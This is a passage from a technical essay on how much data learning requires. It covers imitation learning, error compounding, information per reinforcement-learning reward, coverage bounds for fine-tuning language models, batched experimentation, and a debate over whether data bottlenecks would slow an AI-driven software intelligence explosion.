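They also find that, unlike in DAgger, the expert need not respond to the learner's own mistakes. On a simulated running robot, adding enough noise worked about as well as more elaborate methods that use repeated rounds of expert feedback. On a simulated humanoid, those methods sometimes did worse, partly because poor early policies led to unhelpful states. Adding noise still requires exploration, but the expert visits the unusual states instead of the learner. That is usually safer, though some tasks do not allow deliberate errors.

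### Do a language model's errors multiply with every token?

A common argument is that language models cannot carry out long tasks because they write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a chance e of ruining the answer, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With e = 0.1%, this probability is 37% for 1,000 tokens and 0.005% for 10,000.

The formula is correct if mistakes are independent, equally likely at every token and impossible to repair. Suppose instead that the system can repair mistakes. It makes a mistake at 1% of steps while it is on track, and has a 20% chance of fixing it at each later step. The chance that it is off track then never exceeds 4.8%, however long the task is. Without repairs, it would have only a 37% chance of still being on track after 100 steps. A programming agent can often repair its mistakes by running the program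 and reading the error message. The formula still applies to mistakes that it cannot undo, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

METR's time horizons allow a rough test of whether models fail at a constant rate per minute of task length. If they did, their success rate would fall exponentially with task length, and the length at which a model succeeds half the time would be log 2/log 1.25, or about 3.1, times the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. METR's estimates from late 2025 show larger ratios. The two horizons were 2 hours 42 minutes and 32 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a ratio of about 5, and 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, a ratio of about 11. At a constant failure rate, a model that succeeds 80% of the time on 27-minute tasks would succeed only 9% of the time on tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes, where METR estimated 50%.

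These figures are evidence against a single failure rate for all tasks, but they do not prove that models repair their mistakes. If a model always succeeded at half of the tasks of each length and always failed at the rest, its success rate would not depend on length. Tasks with different constant failure rates would also produce a ratio above 3.1, because successes on long tasks would come mostly from tasks with lower failure rates. The estimates are also uncertain, and METR measures a task's length by the time a human needs, which may not be proportional to the number of tokens.

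### The expert's ceiling

All of these imitation guarantees are relative to the expert's performance. If a doctor's patients recover 60% of the time, a perfect copy of the doctor will also have a 60% recovery rate. The copy repeats the doctor's mistakes because the recordings contain actions but no rewards to show which actions were mistakes.

Copying many experts can work better than copying one if their mistakes differ. Suppose a procedure has ten steps, and each expert picks the right action at each step 90% of the time. If any mistake ruins the procedure, one expert succeeds in 35% of attempts. If 11 experts independently say what they would do at every step and the learner follows the majority, the majority is wrong at a given step about 0.03% of the time, so the learner succeeds in 99.7% of attempts.

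A learner trained with log-loss on all the experts' answers learns that about 90% of experts choose the same action. If it picks actions at random in those proportions, it succeeds only 35% of the time, the same rate as a single expert. It outperforms the experts only if it always picks the most common action.

A learner that copies the majority of experts cannot correct a mistake that most of them share. If most experts hold the same false belief about one step of the procedure, adding more experts makes the learner more certain of the wrong action, and it fails nearly every time. Its success depends on the right answer already being the most common one among the experts.

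A learner can't learn a fact by copying experts if none of their actions reflect it, however many experts it copies. If every doctor prescribes treatment B, their recordings provide no evidence about an untried treatment C. To get that evidence, someone has to give C to patients and record what happens.

Demonstrations can still reduce how much a learner must explore. If an expert knows only the first 15 digits of the blank lock, a learner that copies those digits has 100,000 codes to try instead of 10²⁰.

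## Do the bounds apply to pretrained language models trained by trial and error?

A language model first learns to predict human text, which is behaviour cloning on a vast scale. Developers then train many models further by trial and error, on tasks such as mathematics and programming where a program can check the answer. This further training can work because the pretrained model already gives some good answers a reasonable probability. The bounds for unknown worlds would otherwise seem to make it hopeless, because they grow with the number of states and actions, and a model that chooses among 100,000 tokens at each step has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible answers of 1,000 tokens.

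### What one pass or fail can teach

In the basic method, the model writes several answers to each problem, and each answer earns one point if it is right and none if it is wrong. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If p is the model's success rate on a problem, one result provides at most

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. Dwarkesh Patel's essay *bits per sample* compares this with supervised learning, where the model sees the right answer. If the answer is one token long, seeing it provides −log₂ p bits.

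| Success rate | Average tries to the first success | Most bits from one result | Bits from seeing the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.081 | 6.6 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.011 | 10 |
| One in a million | 1,000,000 | 0.00002 | 20 |

At a success rate of one in 1,000, the model needs about 1,000 tries to get as much information as it would from seeing the answer once.

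Many versions of the method score each answer against the average for its group, so a group in which every answer fails doesn't change the model. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes experiments with 32 answers per problem. At a success rate of one in 1,000, only 3% of such groups would contain a right answer, compared with 97% at a success rate of 10%.

### Few bits per token

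In training by trial and error, longer answers provide less information per token. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that for most of pretraining, each token provides about three bits. An answer with more than 10,000 tokens of reasoning provides at most one bit in total, and a long agent task might use a million tokens for the same bit.

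Thinking Machines tested a consequence of this argument. In one experiment, a model with eight billion parameters attempted about 10,000 mathematics problems 32 times each. The attempts provided at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. If training adds so little information, a small addition to the model should store it. They froze the original model and trained only about three million added parameters, and it performed as well as when the whole model was trained. This fits the argument but doesn't prove it, because three million parameters can store far more than 320,000 bits.

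Critics have questioned what the count means, and *sft v rl* (2025) collects several replies. One is that confirming a one-in-a-million solution should change a model more than confirming a one-in-ten solution. That is correct, since the rare success provides 20 bits, but it happens so seldom that the average stays tiny. Another is that the change to the model's weights is a long list of numbers, even if the reward is a single number. But the model could compute the list, apart from a common multiplier, before receiving the result, so the result still adds at most one bit.

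Denser feedback, such as points for each test a program passes, raises the limit. According to the Oxford Martin essay, a 32-bit score could in theory provide 32 bits, but a model probably could not extract more than a few useful ones. *Learning to Think* (2025) divides the reasoning into stages and rewards each one for the information it adds. This method needs no extra annotations, so any outside information must still come from the answers developers already had.

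Some bits may also be more useful than others. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), which labels itself speculative, argues that every bit from a pass-or-fail result is about the task, while most bits in pretraining are about irrelevant details of the text. As evidence, it reports that training a model to imitate its own successful answers works less well than reinforcement learning, although imitation gives feedback on every token. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model wrote those tokens itself and the only new information is which answers passed.

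A few bits can still be enough if pretraining has narrowed the choice. Choosing the best of 1,000 approaches that a model already knows takes only 10 bits. The same essay reports strong gains after as few as ten training steps. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained this way, attempted 32 questions 16 times each at every step, so ten steps provide up to 5,120 bits, far fewer than learning a language from nothing would take.

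### Coverage in place of the number of states

Let π_ref be the pretrained model and π* the policy that training aims for. The coverage coefficient is

C = max over x and y of π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x),

where x is a prompt and y an answer. If π* always gives an answer that the pretrained model gives once in 1,000 tries, C is 1,000, however many other answers are possible.

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, separate two costs: how many answers the learner checks, and how many it draws from the model. Their learner maximises

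average reward − β · KL(π‖π_ref),

where β sets the penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. The penalty matters more than it may seem. Suppose one answer earns a reward of 1, all others earn 0, and β is 0.1. If the pretrained model gives the right answer once in 1,000 tries, the best policy gives it 96% of the time. If the pretrained model gives it once in a million tries, even the best policy gives it only 2% of the time.

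A learner that only samples answers from its current model and checks them may need on the order of C checks. A learner that explores deliberately can avoid this if differences in reward depend linearly on d known features. It can then estimate the feature weights from common answers and use them to predict the rewards of rare ones. This takes on the order of d²/ε² checks, regardless of C. For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 checks, ignoring constants and logarithms.

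A learner that explores deliberately still needs to draw answers. Foster and colleagues prove that unless a learner checks at least an eighth of all possible answers, the number it must draw in the worst case is on the order of C, up to a limit that grows exponentially with 1/β when d is large enough. In the hard case, a single hidden answer earns a high reward. The learner finds out an answer's features only by drawing it, so it must either draw about C answers or search an exponentially large set of modified models.

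Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, keeps the number of checks low in three steps:

1. It draws many pairs of answers from the pretrained model, and checks a pair only if the difference between their features is unlike those it has already checked.
2. It estimates the weights from the results.
3. It draws more answers from the pretrained model, keeps those with high predicted rewards more often, checks them and updates its estimates.

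The number of checks no longer depends on C, but the number of draws does. With d = 10, β = ε = 0.1 and C = 1,000, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the guarantee requires 10,000 checks and 10¹³ draws. The lower bound on draws is at most 1,000 here, so the guarantee requires at least 10¹⁰ times as many draws as the lower bound. The algorithm also relies on the linear features. Foster and colleagues say that extending it to other kinds of model is perhaps the most important open question.

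A learner that can restart from any partial answer may do much better. Suppose π* gives each of 20 tokens twice the probability that the pretrained model does. Then C is 2²⁰, or about a million, for the whole answer, but only 2 for each token. Foster and colleagues give a second algorithm whose number of draws depends on the per-token value, if the best policy also has a linear form at each token. Saved states help a learner in the same way when it faces a long sequence of risky steps.

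### Rewards only at the end

When the only reward comes at the end, the learner must also work out which steps earned it. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) bounds the extra data this requires using coverability, which describes the task instead of the starting model. Coverability is the smallest number C′ for which, at every step, some fixed distribution gives each state-action pair at least 1/C′ of the probability that any policy under consideration gives it. If the states and actions can be listed, C′ is at most the number of states times the number of actions, but it can be far smaller in a large world where every policy leads to similar states.

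If the total reward lies between 0 and 1 and the learner's functions have d parameters, on the order of

C′dH³/ε²

episodes are enough, ignoring logarithms. With C′ = 100, d = 10, H = 20 and ε = 0.1, that is 800 million episodes. The comparable bound for a learner that sees a reward after every step is lower by a factor of about H, or 40 million. Both bounds assume that the learner's set of functions includes the true values and can represent the results of planning one step ahead.

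Without a bound on coverability, a learner can need far more episodes when it sees only the total reward instead of the reward at each step. Chen and colleagues construct two-step tasks where this change raises the number of episodes needed from on the order of d²/ε² to a number exponential in d.

A simplified example shows how a total reward can lack information that the individual rewards contain. Suppose the learner picks a direction in 100 dimensions, and x, between −1 and 1, measures how closely it matches a hidden direction. The first step gives a reward of 1 + x, and the second gives 0.5 − x if x is below 0.5 and nothing otherwise. A learner that sees the first reward can work out the hidden direction from about 100 noise-free trials. But the total is 1.5 unless x exceeds 0.5, which happens for about one random direction in 20 million.

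### Improvement without outside checks

In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) study a model that trains on its own ratings of its answers. They call this "sharpening" because it concentrates probability on answers the model already rates highly. Their theory uses a simple rating, the probability the model gives to the whole answer.

Finding the most likely answer can be hard even when a model can easily calculate the probability of any given answer. Suppose a model starts its answer with token X 60% of the time and token Y 40% of the time. Ten equally likely answers begin with X, so each has a probability of 6%. One answer begins with Y, so it has a probability of 40%. Choosing the likelier token at each step produces one of the 6% answers. If the model instead draws ten answers at random, it has a 99% chance of drawing the 40% answer at least once.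 It can then train on that answer so that it no longer needs ten draws.

Sharpening is consistent with the data-processing inequality because it saves computation without adding information about the world. If the model's most likely answer is wrong, sharpening makes the model wrong more often.

The cost again depends on coverage, which here means the average of 1/π(y*), where π(y*) is the pretrained model's probability for its own most likely answer. Call this average C*. For a worst-case class of models Π, any method that only draws answers from the pretrained model and reads off their probabilities needs at least on the order of

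C* log|Π| / ε²

draws, ignoring some logarithmic factors, to produce a model that gives the most likely answer more than half the time on all but a fraction ε of prompts. The simple method of drawing many answers per prompt and training on the likeliest matches this bound when the number of answers per prompt is fixed, assuming that the learner's class of models can represent the result. With C* = 100 and ε = 0.1, it needs on the order of 1,000 answers per prompt. The number is larger than 100 because C* is an average, and up to a tenth of prompts could have a most likely answer rarer than one in 1,000.

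Huang and colleagues found two ways to avoid the bound. Drawing more answers only for the prompts that need them reduces the dependence on accuracy from 1/ε² to 1/ε. Deliberate exploration can remove the dependence on coverage if the class of models has enough structure, though not in the worst case. They also tested seven models on six tasks and found that choosing the answer the model itself rated highest out of 50 often gave higher accuracy than choosing the most likely token at each step.

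### Does the training add abilities?

If trial and error only makes a model's existing answers more common, the base model (the model before this training) should solve the same problems given enough tries. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k tries.

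For mathematics, Yue and colleagues compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained on pass-or-fail rewards. The trained models did better on a single try, but the base models overtook them as the number of tries, k, rose to the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, one of the six benchmarks, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. In another comparison, the base model overtook the trained model even though the trained model led by nearly 30% at first. They report the same pattern in programming and visual reasoning.

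A hypothetical example shows how such a reversal can happen. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance per attempt of solving each of 90 problems in a set of 100, and no chance of solving the other 10. Training raises its success rate to 80% on 60 problems but lowers it to zero on the other 40. Pass@1 rises from 4.5% to 48%, while pass@128 falls from about 90% to 60%. Training could have this effect if it strengthens one successful approach so much that the model stops trying others.

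The base models might have guessed some answers by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the hardest solved problems. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one correct chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. In programming, passing all the tests by luck is nearly impossible. Yue and colleagues also compared six training algorithms and found little difference between them. By contrast, training on a stronger model's answers let models solve problems that their base models could not, as expected if demonstrations supply information that the model lacks.

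These experiments measure what particular training runs achieved and do not prove a limit on the method. Yue and colleagues suggest that longer training, better exploration and repeated interaction with an environment might produce new abilities. A higher pass@128 also does not make the base model more useful when nobody can tell which of its 128 answers is right.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its base if the training follows a curriculum, an ordered series of tasks. One reason order could matter is the amount of information each result provides. Suppose a task has ten different steps and the base model gets each right 20% of the time. It completes the whole task about once in ten million tries. Suppose it instead practises the first step until it gets that step right 95% of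 the time, then practises the first two together until it gets the second right 95% of the time too, and so on. When it reaches the last stage, it completes the whole task about 13% of the time, so it needs about eight tries for its first success instead of ten million.

This would be a new ability by Yue and colleagues' measure, since the base model has only about a one in 10,000 chance of solving the task in 1,024 tries. But the base model could already do every step, so part of the disagreement is about whether a new combination of old skills counts as a new ability. The example also depends on someone supplying the shorter tasks and a way to check them.

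Self-play can provide a curriculum without anyone designing one, because a player matched against a copy of itself wins about half its games. Patel's essay cites a famous move by AlphaGo, a program that learned partly by self-play, as a case where reinforcement learning did find a new strategy.

### Inside and outside coverage

Bounds that grow with the number of possible states or action sequences apply to a learner that starts without knowing which actions work. They have little relevance to a pretrained model that already succeeds 1% of the time, because it needs about 100 tries for its first success, however many answers are possible. Similarly, the no-free-lunch theorem assumes that every labelling of the inputs is equally likely, so it does not describe tasks that resemble the model's training text.

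Other bounds apply to a pretrained model as much as to any learner. Confirming that training raised its success rate from 50% to 52% still takes at least about 13,240 independent runs, and finding out what an untried drug does still requires testing it on patients.

The exploration bounds still apply when good answers are so rare that the model almost never produces one. A model that has never seen the code of the blank 20-digit lock gives each code a probability of about 10⁻²⁰, so its coverage coefficient is about 10²⁰ and it must search like any other learner. Developers can sometimes prevent this by training the model further on text that resembles the task before they start rewarding results, which is called mid-training. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* describes the purpose of mid-training as raising the success rate enough for trial and error to begin.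 But mid-training works only if someone has already produced suitable text. For a problem that nobody has come close to solving, the model needs either intermediate tasks it can sometimes complete or an environment that shows when it is getting closer.

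## How fast could a self-improving system gather the data it needs?

A lower bound counts trials, not days. To convert trials into time, let n be the number of trials a learner needs, c the number it can run at once, and ℓ the length of one trial. A learner may also need a minimum number of rounds, r, because it must see some results before it can plan the next trials. The time it needs is then at least

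ℓ × max(n/c, r).

Running more copies in parallel reduces n/c but does not reduce r or ℓ.

### An hour or a year

About 6,800 runs are enough to choose between two AI systems if gaps of less than two percentage points don't matter. By the same calculation, about 270 patients are enough to choose between two treatments if gaps of less than ten points don't matter. Suppose each run takes an hour and each patient needs a year of follow-up:

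| Trials at once | Two AI systems | Two treatments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 283 days | 270 years |
| 100 | 68 hours | 3 years |
| 10,000 | 1 hour | 1 year |

If 10,000 trials run at once, each comparison takes as long as a single trial, and adding more copies doesn't make it faster. Ten improvements, each based on the result of the last, take at least ten hours for the AI systems and ten years for the treatments. If researchers also need a month to design each treatment, the series takes ten years and ten months. An AI that designs each treatment in a minute would shorten this by only 8%.

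Some software trials are slow too. If each trial requires training a large model for three months, ten trials run one after another take two and a half years. Researchers can sometimes shorten a trial by measuring an early sign, such as a blood test result after one month, but they first need evidence that the early sign predicts the final outcome.

### How few rounds are enough?

For bandit problems, a learner needs few rounds of feedback. In *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, Gao, Han and colleagues (2019) study a learner that must divide T trials into M batches and plan each batch before seeing any of its results. In each batch except the last, their method gives every remaining option the same number of trials, then drops the options that are clearly behind. In the last batch, it uses only the option with the best results so far.

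The best schedule depends on how small a gap the learner can detect. After t trials of a few options, it can rule out an option that is worse by much more than 1/√t, but not one that is closer. If the next batch lasts until trial t′, the learner may therefore lose about t′/√t units of reward in it. The worst batch is least costly when this loss is the same for every batch, which means that each batch should end at

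t′ = a√t,

where a is a constant chosen so that the last batch ends at T. With four batches and a million trials, the batches end after about 1,600, 63,000, 398,000 and 1,000,000 trials. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the worst-case regret is:

| Batches | Regret over a million trials |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 1,250 |
| No limit | 1,000 |

Each extra batch roughly halves the gap between the exponent of T and its best value of one half. Squaring the number of trials, T, therefore requires only about one more batch, so the number of batches needed grows as log log T. No schedule can do much better, because with too few batches, at least one starts before the learner knows enough and runs too long. Gao and colleagues prove that choosing batch sizes as results come in lowers the regret by a factor of at most order M². *Batched Kernelized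 Bandits* (2026) proves a lower bound for batches chosen this way in Gaussian-process optimisation, the method used for automated tuning.

A learner needs more batches to match the much lower regret that is possible on an easy problem, where one option is clearly better. A learner that can switch at any time soon stops using the worse options, but one that works in batches has to wait until the current batch ends. If each batch ends after ten times as many trials as the one before, the learner needs six batches to cover a million trials, but it may use a worse option about ten times as long as necessary. If each ends after only twice as many, it needs 20 batches. The number of batches therefore grows as log T, where T is the number of trials, and Gao and colleagues prove that at least order log T/log log T are necessary. *Optimal Batched Linear Bandits* (2024) gives a method for linear rewards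 whose expected number of batches depends on the gap between the best two options and not on T.

In a simulation by Gao and colleagues with three options and 50,000 trials, a method limited to four batches did nearly as well as one with no limit. Having few batches can still be a constraint in medicine, where researchers often use far fewer than log T batches, according to *Batched bandit problems* (2015).

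Finding the best of many candidates with parallel copies also takes several rounds. *Collaborative Learning with Limited Interaction* (Tao, Zhang and Zhou, 2019) measures how much faster K copies find the best candidate than one copy does, when they can share results only between rounds. With one round they share nothing, so they are no faster than a single copy. With R rounds and a fixed time budget, the speedup is at least about K^((R−1)/R), ignoring logarithmic factors. For 10,000 copies, that is 100 with two rounds, about 460 with three and 1,000 with four. The copies waste many trials on weak candidates until they have shared enough results to know which ones are close to the best.

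### When each step depends on the last

Long tasks can require far more rounds. Take the 20-digit lock whose display shows after each digit whether the entry is still correct. One learner needs at most 181 attempts, one after another. Ten copies can try all ten values of the next digit at once, so they find one digit per round. A hundred copies can try every pair of digits and find two per round:

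| Copies | Rounds | Time if an attempt takes a day | Time if it takes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 20 days | 20 years |
| 100 | 10 | 10 days | 10 years |
| 10,000 | 5 | 5 days | 5 years |
| 10 billion | 2 | 2 days | 2 years |

Halving the number of rounds means squaring the number of copies. *The Horizon Threshold in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reward-Free Exploration* (Barnea, Levy and Mansour, 2026) uses a lock of this kind to prove a general bound for a learner that must understand a world well enough to plan for any reward specified later. With A actions, H steps and ρ < H rounds, the learner needs at least on the order of A^((H−1)/ρ)/ρ copies.

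Barnea and colleagues also give a method that needs only H rounds and a number of copies that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. For an accuracy of 0.1 in a world with two states, ten actions and 20 steps, the guarantee still requires about 4 × 10¹² copies, ignoring constants and logarithms, although ten are enough for the lock. They leave open whether parallel learning has to use this many.

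*Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for Multi-batch Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) studies learners that keep one policy throughout each batch and whose regret must grow only as √K over K episodes. With H steps per episode and A actions, order H + log log K batches are enough, and at least order H/log_A K + log log K are necessary. The proof of the lower bound puts several combination locks in a row, each too long to open by luck in K episodes. The learner can't prepare for a lock until it has opened the one before, so each lock takes at least one more change of policy. With a million episodes, ten actions and 200 steps per episode, the construction has seven locks and the learner needs at least six batches.

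*Sample-Efficiency in Multi-Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that even when a learner can describe its problem with d numerical features, the number of rounds must grow at least as fast as log log d to keep the number of queries polynomial in d. This growth is extremely slow, but no fixed number of rounds is enough for every d.

A simulator can remove the need for multiple rounds. If the learner can start the lock with any number of digits already correct, it can test all ten values of all 20 digits at once, which takes 200 queries and one round. Programmers can often do the same with software by testing each part of a program separately. Researchers can't test a drug this way if it takes effect only after earlier treatment has changed the patient's condition.

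### The dispute over data

Researchers disagree about how long data would delay a self-improving AI. In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Tom Davidson considers a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and rapidly improve their own software inside a data centre. He accepts that today's methods would need huge amounts of data to learn every job, but expects these systems to invent a learning algorithm that needs no more data than a person does.

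The algorithm would come mostly from work on digital tasks, so Davidson's argument depends on it working for other tasks too. He distinguishes a trained network from the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's algorithm can learn both games. The Transformer, a network design developed for text, also works for images, sound and robot control. The human ability to learn evolved among hunters, yet people use it to learn physics. AI companies could also test an algorithm on unfamiliar digital tasks and a few physical ones, then revise it, which evolution could not do on purpose.

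The new algorithm would still need examples of each job. Davidson proposes that 1,000 people in each job record their screens and wear head cameras for four months, which would produce about 300 years of experience. Skills specific to one role would take longer, because the AI would have to follow the one person who does that job. He worries more that companies would refuse to share their data, though he expects competition and exclusive contracts to overcome this. He guesses that AI would learn most work in competitive industries within a year of the software explosion.

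Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports several objections to this kind of forecast. Tom Reed, a former researcher at GovAI, argues that much of the necessary data doesn't exist yet, because some of the knowledge is only in people's heads and some depends on studies nobody has run. He expects that even if every employee of the chip maker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work, researchers would need months of recordings to begin, the first attempt would fail, and such delays would add several years.

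Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice environments for AI training, says the shortage of human experts limits how many it can make. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects models to need enormous numbers of expert demonstrations in every field. Other sceptics point to self-driving cars, which took decades because developers could not safely let them learn by trial and error at full speed. Davidson and his critics mostly agree that experiments that must be done one after another would still take time.

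### What a learner can carry from one task to another

A simple calculation shows when experience on other tasks reduces the data that a new task needs. Suppose a learner has G possible families of rules, each with |F| rules. One family contains a perfect rule for every task, but the learner doesn't know which. It sees m labelled examples of each of n tasks, then chooses one family, and a rule from that family for each task, that fit all the examples.

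1. If the chosen rules have an average error rate above ε, the chance that they fit all mn examples is at most e^(−εmn).
2. There are G|F|ⁿ ways to choose a family and one of its rules for each task.
3. The chance that any bad choice fits everything is therefore at most G|F|ⁿe^(−εmn). It is below δ if

m ≥ [log|F| + (log G + log(1/δ))/n]/ε.

The examples needed to find the family, set by log G, are divided among the tasks, but each task needs its own examples to find its rule, set by log|F|. Suppose log G is 900, log|F| is 100, ε is 1% and δ is 5%. By this formula, a learner with one task needs about 100,300 examples. With 100 tasks, it needs about 10,900 per task, and adding more tasks never brings that number below 10,000.

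The formula gives a sufficient amount of data, not a minimum, but even a better method would need some data to learn the task's own rule. If all e¹⁰⁰ rules in the family are equally likely, identifying the right one takes 144 bits. By Fano's inequality, a learner that receives yes-or-no labels needs at least about 136 of them to do this with a 5% chance of error, even if it knows the family from the start. A better algorithm could therefore reduce the 10,000 examples considerably, but not below this bound.

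Davidson's recordings of a thousand people working for four months provide about 85,000 working days. If each day counts as an independent demonstration and the learner lacks 1,000 nats of information about how people do the job, the earlier bound for imitation guarantees that it will act differently from them on at most 1.2% of days. If it lacks 100,000 nats, the bound guarantees nothing. Learning related jobs first or using a better algorithm could reduce the missing information, but nobody has measured how much is missing for a typical job.

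Three hundred years of recordings made in parallel also differ from one long career. They would contain about 33 examples of an event that a worker meets once in ten years, but one met once in 1,000 years would have only a 28% chance of appearing. If a decision takes a year to succeed or fail, no recording would show both the decision and its result, though company records might. Copying these workers would not by itself teach the AI more than they collectively knew.

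### From digital tasks to physical ones

The calculation assumes that the new task belongs to the same family as the old ones. Two learning algorithms could do equally well on every digital task and still differ on factory work, so digital tests would not show which is better at it. Davidson's examples make successful transfer more plausible, but they are all successes, and researchers would be less likely to remember designs that worked only on text.

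Checking whether one algorithm transfers across physical jobs may take little data. If it fails on more than 5% of them, it has less than a 5% chance of succeeding on all 60 jobs in a random sample. Sixty successes would be good evidence that it transfers, and developers could run all the tests in parallel. Each test would last as long as the AI takes to learn a job and show that it can do it, which is over a year if mistakes in that job take a year to appear. If the algorithm fails, developers have to revise it and test again, so the number of revisions could matter more than the number of jobs.

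Reed's point about missing studies fits the theory well. If no existing data distinguish two possible effects of a drug, a better learning algorithm can't distinguish them either. The TSMC example is less certain, because the time depends on how many rounds of recording and revision the AI needs. Three rounds of six months would take a year and a half, even with cameras on everyone. But no theorem gives the number of rounds needed to learn to make chips, and a better learner might need only one.

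The shortage of experts that McIntyre describes limits c, the number of parallel copies. If 1,000 environments each take an expert one week and only 20 experts are available, the work takes 50 weeks. AI systems could shorten this if they learned to build good environments themselves. Patel's estimate is based on how much data present models need, so it does not establish how much a better method would need.

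### How far are present methods from the bounds?

A better algorithm can approach a lower bound but not go below it, so the possible savings depend on how far above the bound current methods are. Researchers can calculate this gap for some small problems. In the example with four candidates, Track-and-Stop used 2.3 times as many runs as the lower bound, so a better method could save at most 57% of those runs.

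For learning to drive or run a company, the distance is mostly unmeasured. Calculating a bound requires a precise description of all the worlds the learner might face, and nobody has one for such tasks. Comparisons with people give only a rough idea. Transformer reports that a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive, many orders of magnitude less than Waymo's self-driving cars needed. But the teenager has already spent about 90,000 waking hours learning to see, move and predict what other people will do, so the comparison shows only that 20 hours can be enough for a learner with that background.

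Davidson is unsure how much language models' training has improved in this respect. He expects other methods to help, such as letting a model learn from what it sees during a task without changing its weights.

### Would progress keep accelerating?

Davidson concedes that data would cause some delays within the software explosion. When AI systems invent a new technique, they will have no large body of human writing to learn it from. Training data will also become harder to improve once they are better than anything people can produce. He would be surprised if such delays more than doubled the length of the explosion, and he argues that they would not stop it from accelerating. If three steps would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months, and each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, so each step still takes half as long as the one before.

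That is correct for a delay proportional to the length of the step. But if every step also needs a fixed three-month trial, the steps take 15, 9, 6 and 4.5 months, and no later step can take less than three months.

The smaller an improvement is, the more trials it takes to confirm. Suppose each new version runs trials twice as fast as the last, but each improvement is half as large as the previous one. Confirming each improvement then takes four times as many trials, and so twice as long, as confirming the one before. Improvements don't have to shrink like this, and researchers can measure some of them, such as a large saving in computing power, with few trials.

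Davidson also points out that AI researchers can run more experiments without more data, because they can reuse the same data. This works for training data, but reusing test data can make useless changes look like improvements, as the random-answer test set showed.

### Ten thousand similar researchers

Nathan Lambert's case for slower progress is mainly about research rather than data. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he predicts that AI will become central to its own development but that progress will look more linear than exponential. He gives three reasons:

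- AI agents are good at improving a single score, while the best researchers make many ideas work together and balance many measures at once.
- Adding more agents brings smaller and smaller gains. A researcher can use three or four well, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day.
- Company leaders will still decide who gets computing power, and are unlikely to give AI systems billions of dollars' worth to use alone.

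For the second reason, he cites Amdahl's law from computer design. If a share s of the work must happen in sequence and c agents divide the rest, the work goes faster by a factor of

1/[s + (1 − s)/c].

If 10% of the work must happen in sequence, ten agents are 5.3 times as fast as one, 100 are 9.2 times as fast, and 10,000 are just under ten times as fast. The theorems about rounds help explain why some work must happen in sequence, but they do not give the percentage for AI research. Lambert expects the final limits to be human judgement and the time needed for experiments. Better AI judgement could remove the first limit, but experiments would still take time.

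He also argues that similar models tend to propose similar ideas. If 10,000 agents each estimate how promising an idea is, and their errors have a correlation of 0.1, averaging their estimates is only as accurate as averaging ten independent ones. The problem is smaller when the agents run experiments instead of giving opinions. Ten thousand identical agents that each test a different patient or program still collect 10,000 separate results, provided the patients or programs are independent.
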